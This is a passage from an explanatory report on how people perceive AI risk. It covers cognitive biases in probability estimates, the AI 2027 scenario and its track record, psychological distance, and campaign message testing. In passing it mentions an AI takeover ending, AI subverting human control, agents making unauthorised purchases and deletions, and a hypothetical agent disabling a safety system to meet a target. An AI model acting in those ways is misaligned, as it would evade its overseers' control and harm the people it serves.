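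Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that talk of extinction had caused the effects its critics describe. Investment in generative AI had risen almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction hypothesis is largely unsupported. They accept that some trade-offs exist, since removing biased text from training data, for instance, may do little to prevent extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so critics may question the paper's impartiality.

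*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reports of AI committees in 18 American states. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%, but none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. The committees covered AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and 11 of the 18 gave economic growth as a reason for their work. Hopes of new jobs and investment may take more of legislators' time away from present harms than talk of extinction does.

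The companies' safety rules fit the distraction hypothesis better. Silva points out that most developers' frameworks for deciding when to restrict a model cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but set no limit for discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. A company may deal with discrimination under other policies, but those may not require it to hold back a model.

### Whether one worry leads to another

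Concern about extinction could also increase concern about other harms. Someone who learns that developers can't fully control their systems may well trust the same developers less with private data. The rise in Study 1 fits this idea, as do the polls in which many people worry about both human survival and everyday harm.

Another possible explanation for the polls is that some people worry more about everything. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) divided American adults into four groups by their concerns about AI. The group that worried least about AI also saw local driving problems as least severe, and reading about superintelligence is unlikely to have caused that difference. But the groups also differed in what they worried about, so a general tendency to worry can't be the whole explanation.

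Present harms and extinction risks may be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, a government might struggle to contain a pandemic if AI-generated misinformation had destroyed trust in its advice. Some remedies would help with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, suggest audits that look for both bias and signs that a system is subverting human control.

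### Where agents fall in a two-way split

Near-term autonomy risk does not fit neatly into either of the narratives that Hoes and Gilardi compared. Their factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, separated existential risks from immediate ones, but the method can only sort the risks that a questionnaire includes.

Other classifications group agents with existential risks or leave them out. Allaham and colleagues counted loss of control and misaligned AI as existential risks, alongside human extinction. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the South Korean internet company NAVER defines loss of control as severe disempowerment of the human species and says this goes far beyond current automation. By that definition, the Hugging Face breach was not a loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading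 to Loss of Control* (2025) also links loss of control to existential risk, but it recognises degrees of severity, and its case studies concern ordinary control systems that contain AI.

Talk of extinction may therefore draw attention away from near-term autonomy risk more easily than from bias or job losses, which already have campaigners, laws and regular news coverage. Researchers could test this by repeating Hoes and Gilardi's design with an extra group that reads about real incidents with agents, and by asking all participants about unauthorised purchases and deletions as well as extinction and bias.

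## How vivid examples and detailed scenarios change estimates of likelihood

The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments came with only a few lines of text, whereas *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story month by month. AI agents at a fictional company, OpenBrain, learn to do AI research and help build increasingly capable successors. In one of the two endings, the AI takes over and humanity dies out.

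A story like this is *vivid*, meaning concrete, emotionally striking and easy to picture. Psychologists have found several ways in which examples, details and stories can make an event seem more or less likely. The evidence that vividness alone changes these estimates is weaker than many people assume.

### Events that are easy to recall or imagine

The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman named it in 1973. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names, for example those of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and said whether it contained more women or men. Of 99 people, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group.

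In another demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman found that most people said letters such as K appear more often at the start of an English word than as the third letter, although the reverse is true. They argued that people find it easier to think of words by their first letter. But when Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested a wider set of letters in 1998, they did not find the bias that availability predicts.

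Evidence about real dangers fits the theory better. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, about 80% of people thought accidents killed more Americans than strokes did, though strokes killed nearly twice as many. Accidents make the news far more often. According to *Memory and Probability*, people tend to overestimate an unlikely event when something prompts them to think of it, and to neglect it when nothing does. People asked about extinction from AI in a poll may therefore give a higher estimate than they would act on the next day.

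An event can also come to mind easily because somebody has just imagined it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory, although the exercise gave neither group any new information about the candidates. Also asking students to explain the imagined result made little difference to their estimates.

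In his second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, but trying to imagine one that is hard to picture can make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them, while those who struggled to imagine the obscure symptoms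 thought they were less likely to catch it.

If the same is true of AI, a campaigner who asks people to picture a superintelligence ending the world could make the danger seem less likely, because few people can picture how it would happen. Most people can easily picture an agent spending money from a stored card, but how easily they can picture either event has nothing to do with how likely it is.

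Imagining a scenario can still help people learn from accurate figures. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes a 2021 study by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues. Participants estimated their local risk of meeting someone with Covid-19 and then saw the real figure. Those who had first imagined a scene involving the virus adjusted their beliefs more when the figure surprised them. The exercise worked because participants were given a correct figure, and no one yet has one for the risk of extinction from AI.

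### Adding details

A scenario becomes less probable with every detail its author adds, because every detail is another thing that has to come true. Yet added detail often makes a scenario seem more likely to readers. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

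Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion made the second scenario more convincing by giving a reason for the break, even though the scenario was less probable because it required both events.

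A forecast about agents could mislead people in the same way. "An AI agent will cause a major power cut by 2030" may sound far-fetched. "By 2030, a power company will give an agent control of its network to save money, the agent will switch off a safety system to meet its target, and a city will lose power" may sound more believable, although it describes only one way the first could come true.

Gabriele Paolacci and colleagues replicated the Linda result in 2010 with Mechanical Turk workers, students and users of internet forums. Most people in each group made the mistake. But the size of the effect depends on how the question is worded. Tversky and Kahneman also asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second group got the higher figure from 65% of people. When the question was how many of 100 men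 fell into each group, only 25% made that mistake. Counting cases makes it easier to see that one group contains the other, so a writer could ask readers in how many of 100 possible futures a scenario would happen.

### Splitting an event into parts

According to *support theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, the probability people assign to an event depends on how it is described. Listing the event's parts, or *unpacking* it, usually raises the total probability they assign. Tversky and Koehler asked 120 students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause.

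| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole | Sum of estimates for three parts | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% (heart disease, cancer, other) | About 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% (accident, homicide, other) | About 8% |

Unpacking raised the estimate for natural causes closer to the truth, but it also raised the estimate for unnatural causes, which was already four times too high. A list of ways AI could cause a disaster would probably make people think one is more likely, but that would make their estimates more accurate only if they were too low to begin with.

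*Memory and Probability* suggests that recall explains this effect. People recall few events from the category "other causes" because those events have little in common, while naming cancer brings cases of cancer to mind. But in 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unpacking a category into unusual examples could lower the estimate for the whole. Someone who wants to convey the overall risk from AI could therefore lead people to underestimate it by choosing strange examples.

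Giving a probability for each way an outcome could happen can also make the outcome seem less likely. Suppose a manager tells staff that an agent has a 20% chance of losing important files this year: 8% by accidental deletion, 7% by overwriting and 5% by moving them to the wrong place. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people thought an outcome was less likely after they learned the probability of each separate path to it. Later experiments confirmed the effect but found that much of it came from a small number of people who missed the total and gave extremely low estimates, so the manager should repeat the 20% after the list.

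### When people ignore the probability

In 2002, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term *probability neglect* for a tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and give little thought to its likelihood. He asked law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median answer was $25 for a one-in-a-million risk and $100 for a one-in-100,000 risk. When he described it as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both.

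Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had found a similar pattern in 2001. People would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18. Peter McGraw and colleagues later argued that emotion was not the whole explanation, because people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability but have no obvious way to do this for a shock.

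*Risk as Feelings* distinguishes *anticipatory* emotions, such as dread felt now, from *anticipated* emotions, such as the regret people expect to feel later. A frightening story can produce dread without giving readers any reason to change their estimate of the risk. This is another reason polls about concern are a poor guide to how likely people think a disaster is. As Price argues, it isn't irrational to worry about a small chance of extinction, but it is a mistake to worry no more about a 10% chance than about one in a million.

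### Vividness, stories and statistics

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed experiments on vividness in 1982 and found little evidence that the most vivid message always has the most effect. Concrete language, photographs and video usually persuaded people no better than plainer versions of the same information. Case histories often had more influence than statistics, but this could be because people make poor use of statistics. They thought vividness might matter mainly when several messages compete for attention, as they do in a newspaper but not in most laboratory experiments.

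Later reviews have found somewhat more evidence that vividness persuades, including a 2016 meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola in which vivid messages were more persuasive on average. But vivid details can distract people from an argument. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly showed in 1993 that people who were not paying close attention remembered vivid messages less well than plain ones and found them less convincing.

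Stories are not always more persuasive than statistics. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. Traci Freling and colleagues reported in 2020 that statistics were generally more persuasive, but that stories were more persuasive when people felt emotionally involved, for example because the threat was severe or concerned their own health. The threat in a story about AI ending the world is probably severe enough to have this effect.

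People also remember stories longer than statistics. Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann found in 2024 that the effect of a statistic on beliefs shrank by 73% within a day, compared with 32% for a story. Most experiments on AI messages measure attitudes within minutes, so they may underestimate the effect of stories relative to statistics.

The best-known example of a vivid case influencing people more than statistics is the *identifiable victim effect*, the idea that people give more to help one named person than to help many unnamed ones. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. In 2016, Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the existing studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying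 the victim and people's responses, which means that identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in those responses. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated the 2007 experiment with 1,004 people and found no support for the effect.

The better-supported mechanisms all involve what a message makes people think about, such as an example, a cause or a list of possibilities. This fits Bingaman and colleagues' finding that pictures of killer robots had no clear effect by themselves.

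### Two sums

Suppose a story about AI taking over has five steps, and each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33%, so it will probably not come true even though every step is likely.

Suppose AI could cause a disaster in ten independent ways, each with a 3% chance. The chance of avoiding each one is 97%, so the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 26%, even though each scenario is very unlikely on its own.

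*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model *conjunctive* if several conditions must occur together for the disaster to happen, and *disjunctive* if any one of them is enough. People tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance.

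A detailed story about an AI disaster can lead people to overestimate the chance of that story and underestimate the chance of AI disasters overall. A reader of *AI 2027* might overestimate the chance of events unfolding as it describes. Another reader might reject the story because one step seems implausible, and forget the other ways people could lose control of AI.

These figures depend heavily on their assumptions. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance instead of 80%, the chance of the story rises from 33% to 59%. If each of the ten routes has a 1% chance instead of 3%, the total falls from 26% to about 10%. The routes may also overlap, and if the ten 3% routes all happened together or not at all, the total would be 3%.

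The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in his review *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, compares the story in *AI 2027* to the Linda problem and calls it a work of fiction, not science. He supposes that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, each with a 5% chance, and multiplies those chances to get about 1 in 26 billion. He says the chance of AI replacing humanity in this way within ten years is indistinguishable from zero.

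Marcus admits that he assumed the eight events were independent for simplicity, but this assumption greatly affects the result. If a company had already built an AI that was excellent at AI research, the next advance would be much more likely than it is today. His figure of 5% was also a guess. Even if it were right, the result would apply only to this story, not to every way AI might take over.

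Forecasters can underestimate an outcome if they split it into stages and don't raise the chance of passing later stages to reflect success at earlier ones. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the later ones should go up.

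Multiplying the probabilities of steps can still be useful if the forecaster allows for this. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used conditional steps, allowed for uncertainty about each one, and put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. That estimate covers only the route he broke into steps, and other routes would add to the risk.

### Takeover films

More people have seen *The Terminator* than have read *AI 2027*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that people mentioned such films more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI. He thinks they treat the films as historical cases rather than prophecies, as if the events had happened on another planet and might happen here too.

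Yudkowsky argues that a storyteller has to choose one future and fill it with details, and can never write "I don't know". Films also need a fight that the heroes might win. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that no film shows humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, because this would not be much fun to watch.

He also objects to starting a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*. So many futures are possible that a person needs a great deal of evidence to single out one as worth discussing. People who start from a film skip the step of gathering that evidence. They then argue about whether robots would win a war and never ask what other kinds of AI could exist.

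For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020. The scholars thought that popular stories presented AI as either a cure for everything or a threat, and left out its everyday uses. These are informed opinions about how stories affect the public, and the study did not measure those effects.

Research on climate change suggests that a disaster film can make people more worried about a danger while making it seem less likely. In 2006 Thomas Lowe and colleagues studied British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which climate change causes a sudden ice age. The film made viewers more worried about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events. Viewers also found it hard to separate the science from the fiction. A film about killer robots could likewise make people more afraid of AI but less convinced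 that it will do anything dangerous.

### The case for writing scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and a former OpenAI researcher, told Jasmine Sun that a scenario forecast differs from fiction because the forecaster is trying to predict what will happen. He and his colleagues wrote one period at a time, asked what would follow, and then scrapped the result and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging, but Kokotajlo says the events were the team's best guess. Even a sincere guess about exactly what happens in a given month is very likely to be wrong, because it includes so many details.

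A detailed scenario is useful partly because critics can see the assumptions behind it. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that in the scenario AI cures cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people in 2030 still have no good protection against engineered diseases. He finds this combination implausible and imagines wearable devices that would protect people from infections. A general warning that AI could kill everyone would not have revealed this assumption about weak defences.

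Other readers criticized the timing. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) disputed the dates in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, even though their company, FutureSearch, had contributed forecasts to the project. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the scenario unrealistically smooth because wars, scandals and new laws will probably interrupt AI development, and such surprises can delay it more than they can speed it up. But adding a particular war to the scenario would make it even less likely to come true.

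The title also misled people about the authors' forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match human abilities, but that their median estimates were later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and smaller chances to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the combined chance first passes 50%, and there is an 80% chance of it happening after 2027. The team added a note explaining this in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

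### How the predictions have fared

Another advantage of a scenario over a vague warning is that its precise predictions can be shown to be wrong. Kokotajlo had some success with an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who did not know when that scenario was written could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. Alexander writes the blog, so this is not an independent judgement.

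*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that speed, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18. The table shows some of the individual results. The last row is from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

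| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The authors also judged that most of the events they described were happening on schedule. They had predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants, but that these agents would be unreliable and few people would use them. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) agrees that this prediction held up well, as did the prediction that agents would do much better in coding and research. Marcus had accepted from the start that agents would be unreliable, but he doubted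 that they would greatly help AI research by the end of 2025.

Progress then sped up, and by August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70 to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, because most experts and professional forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. His overall figure comes from the *AI 2027* team's scoring of its own forecast, but his revenue comparison does not.

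In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If METR's estimate is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up this large by November less than a 4% chance. They all now expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of this at a little under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome and advises people to also prepare for later dates.

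These scores are good evidence that the authors understood how fast AI would advance, but much weaker evidence for the ending, because nobody can yet check whether a superintelligence would kill people. A reader who trusts the last chapter because the first ones came true is judging the story as a whole, though its later steps need their own evidence.

The changing dates also affected how people reacted. By early 2026 the estimates behind *AI 2027* had moved into the 2030s, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported this under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Lovely's *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as saying that the idea of imminent human-level AI had effectively been proved wrong. W. F. Twyman writes in *The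 Good News* that *AI 2027* had filled him with existential dread, and that he began to relax when he noticed the forecast moving past 2030.

In July 2026 the same team published *AI 2040*. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the team meant it as a strategy for avoiding disaster, not a prediction, and still expected companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. Twyman, however, took its title to mean that the great moment was now 13 years further away.

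## Making a remote risk feel personal

A later date, like the one that reassured Twyman, makes a danger feel more remote without making it smaller. *Psychological distance* is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. Some campaigners think the public ignores AI risk because it feels remote in all these ways, and that a message about people's own jobs, children or bank accounts would get their attention. In experiments, researchers have quite reliably made risks feel closer, but have changed opinions about policy less reliably. The main studies did not check whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

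### Distance and abstract thinking

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, argue that people form a more abstract *construal*, or mental picture, of an event the further it is from their direct experience. A year before a wedding, a guest may think about love and celebration, but the day before, about what to wear and how to get there. By the same logic, people who expect to use an AI agent in ten years might worry vaguely about "technology out of control", while people who start using one tomorrow would ask which card it can charge.

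The theory was the basis for hundreds of experiments, but it has done badly in recent attempts to repeat them. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. For each of 19 everyday actions, participants chose between an abstract description of its purpose and a concrete description of its practical steps. Locking a door, for example, could be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". People who imagined the actions happening next year chose, on average, only 0.32 more abstract descriptions than people who imagined them happening tomorrow, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study.

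Distance in space and in likelihood had even smaller effects, which could easily be due to chance. Social distance at first showed the opposite of the predicted effect, because the abstract descriptions tended to sound more flattering and people preferred flattering descriptions of somebody close to them. After Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was almost exactly zero.

A reply in the same journal, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations, and confusing or weak ways of creating distance. It also reports a new study in which distance in time did have an effect. Inattention is probably not the main reason, because the results hardly changed when Calderon and colleagues removed the 17% of participants who failed a comprehension check. Separately, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level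 Theory* (2025), by another team, repeated 20 published studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate.

These failures concern whether distance makes people think abstractly. Climate campaigners have often relied on a different claim, that people do more about a danger when it feels close. But *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, notes that there is little evidence that making a danger feel close works on its own. Many of the supporting findings are correlations, and people who already care about climate change may be quicker to notice its effects nearby.

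### A story about the reader's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make risks feel closer by having people write about them with an AI system. Their two experiments dealt with science funding and attacks on satellites, not AI risk, but the method could work for almost any subject.

Each participant first answers questions about their own life. The system uses the answers to write the opening of a story in which the event begins to affect them. It then predicts the consequences for them and works out a plot, which they do not see. The participant continues the story, and whenever they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore. In early tests, people disliked being told what they were feeling, so the researchers instructed the system to leave thoughts and emotions to the participant.

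In the first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, the story began with a 14-month wait for a specialist's appointment, caused by cuts to grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted daily life. In each experiment, one comparison group read a *vignette*, a short story that experts had written on the same subject. The other used the same writing system for an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for both experiments.

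The table shows how far the personalised stories raised each outcome above the two comparison groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness | Expert vignette | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness | Unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert vignette | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated story | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

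A gain of 0.36 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the vignette group to about its 64th percentile. The gain in closeness was nearly the same in both experiments, but the comparison with the vignette is fairer in the second. The science funding vignette was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so it described a benefit of research to somebody else. The satellite vignette described how an attack would disrupt everyday life, as the personalised stories did.

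The measure of closeness also gave the personalised stories an advantage. One question asked whether people could clearly imagine how funding cuts might affect them, just after one group had spent six minutes imagining that. The experiments tested the whole system at once, so they can't separate the effect of the personal details from the effect of writing about the subject instead of reading about it.

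Policy attitudes changed much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the first experiment, attitudes changed among people who knew little about the subject and hardly at all among the rest. But the researchers also changed their questions between the two experiments. One of the two science attitude questions asked how much American science had benefited the respondent over the past decade, which is not really about policy.

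If the explanation is right, a personal story might change opinions about permissions for AI agents more than opinions about extinction, though nobody has tested this. The effect would differ because few people have considered agent permissions, while extinction has been in the news for years.

Participants' comments are better evidence of what they understood. In the satellite experiment, about a third of the useful comments on what had worked came from people who described discovering a hidden dependence in their own lives, such as how much they relied on card and phone payments. Others doubted the story, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The 14-month wait helped some people picture the effect of the cuts but gave others a specific claim to reject.

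Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the system to make an invented risk feel just as personal as a real one. They measured closeness and attitudes immediately after the writing, so nobody knows how long the effects last.

### Choosing the best and worst messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages about AI in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

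This method is *best-worst scaling*. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose ten people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 4 | 1 | +0.3 |
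| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 0 | 5 | −0.5 |

The method forces people to choose, so they can't call every message important, as they often do on ordinary rating scales. But it only ranks the messages, so people who found all four alarming could produce the same table as people who found all four dull. The scores always add up to zero, so some messages have to score low. If the researchers replaced the jobs and children messages with weaker ones, the score for extinction would probably rise without anyone changing their mind about it.

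In the real test, jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk lowest. The summary in the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", which slightly overstates the result, because existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages per theme, one that scores badly can also lower the whole theme's average. In the mental health theme, a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did very badly. Without it, the theme scored about zero.

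None of the six themes covered AI agents that exceed their permissions, so the result can't show whether a message about an agent emptying someone's bank account would do as well as one about jobs or as badly as one about extinction. The test also did not measure what people believed about AI, before or after, or whether anyone later signed a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the campaign organisations Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want a public movement that will press governments to regulate AI, so they measured which messages might mobilise people. But participants in their focus groups, who cared a great deal about jobs, rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

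### Why extinction scored badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own experience. They admit they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to messages about AI.

The first explanation comes from *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". But in *Many Labs 4*, 17 laboratories tested 1,550 people and could not reproduce one of the theory's classic findings, that thinking about their own death makes people identify more strongly with their culture. *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* (2020) found evidence against the effect.

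*Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed at least 643 studies of terror management theory. According to *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a Replication Index blog post about the review, the average effect looked strong until the reviewers checked for bias and found clear signs that researchers had mainly reported results that supported the theory. One part of the theory has held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife and colleagues (2025) confirmed with 3,447 people that researchers can prompt thoughts of death. This does not show that people then reject the message that prompted those thoughts.

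Research on *fear appeals*, messages that try to persuade people by frightening them, tests this more directly. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with a total of 27,372 people. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. The paper found no circumstances in which such messages reliably backfired. The table shows how the average effect varied with the message's content.

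| Content of the message | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Says that people can act, or that acting will help | 0.43 | 92 |
| Says neither | 0.21 | 154 |
| Stresses both personal risk and severity | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| Mentions death (effect on the same day) | 0.16 | 70 |
| Does not mention death (effect on the same day) | 0.34 | 124 |

Messages that mentioned death had about half as much effect as those that didn't on the day people saw them, though Tannenbaum and colleagues did not count this difference as statistically reliable. The comparison is also between separate studies, which differed in many other ways. Mentioning death may weaken a message at first, but these messages still had a small effect.

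The message test gives little support to the idea that people avoid the subject of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than messages about extinction, although such weapons are designed to kill large numbers of people. In the focus groups, participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues also suggested that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. By September 2026, 73% of Americans were telling pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people can't face the subject. The poll is still compatible with the ranking, because people can fear extinction and find a message about jobs more persuasive.

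The second explanation, *exponential growth bias*, is the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. If an agent can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that task length doubles every six months, it will double ten times in five years. The agent could then complete tasks that take a person 1,024 hours, which is about half a year of full-time work. Someone who expected the task length to grow by one hour every six months would predict only 11 hours. Trippenbach and colleagues think this bias makes scenarios such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic.

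The bias is well documented and may well lead people to underestimate future agents, but it explains the ranking less convincingly. Large job losses also depend on AI improving quickly, yet messages about jobs scored highest. Researchers could test the explanation by showing some participants the arithmetic first and seeing whether messages about extinction then did better.

The third explanation draws on the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Fear-appeal research gives some support to making a risk personal, but not to this memory-based explanation. One breast cancer message told women that one in fourteen would develop the disease, and a more personal version added "You also run that risk!" Messages that stressed both personal risk and severity had a larger average effect than those that stressed severity alone, but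 the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Most of the studies were also about health, where people can often reduce their own risk.

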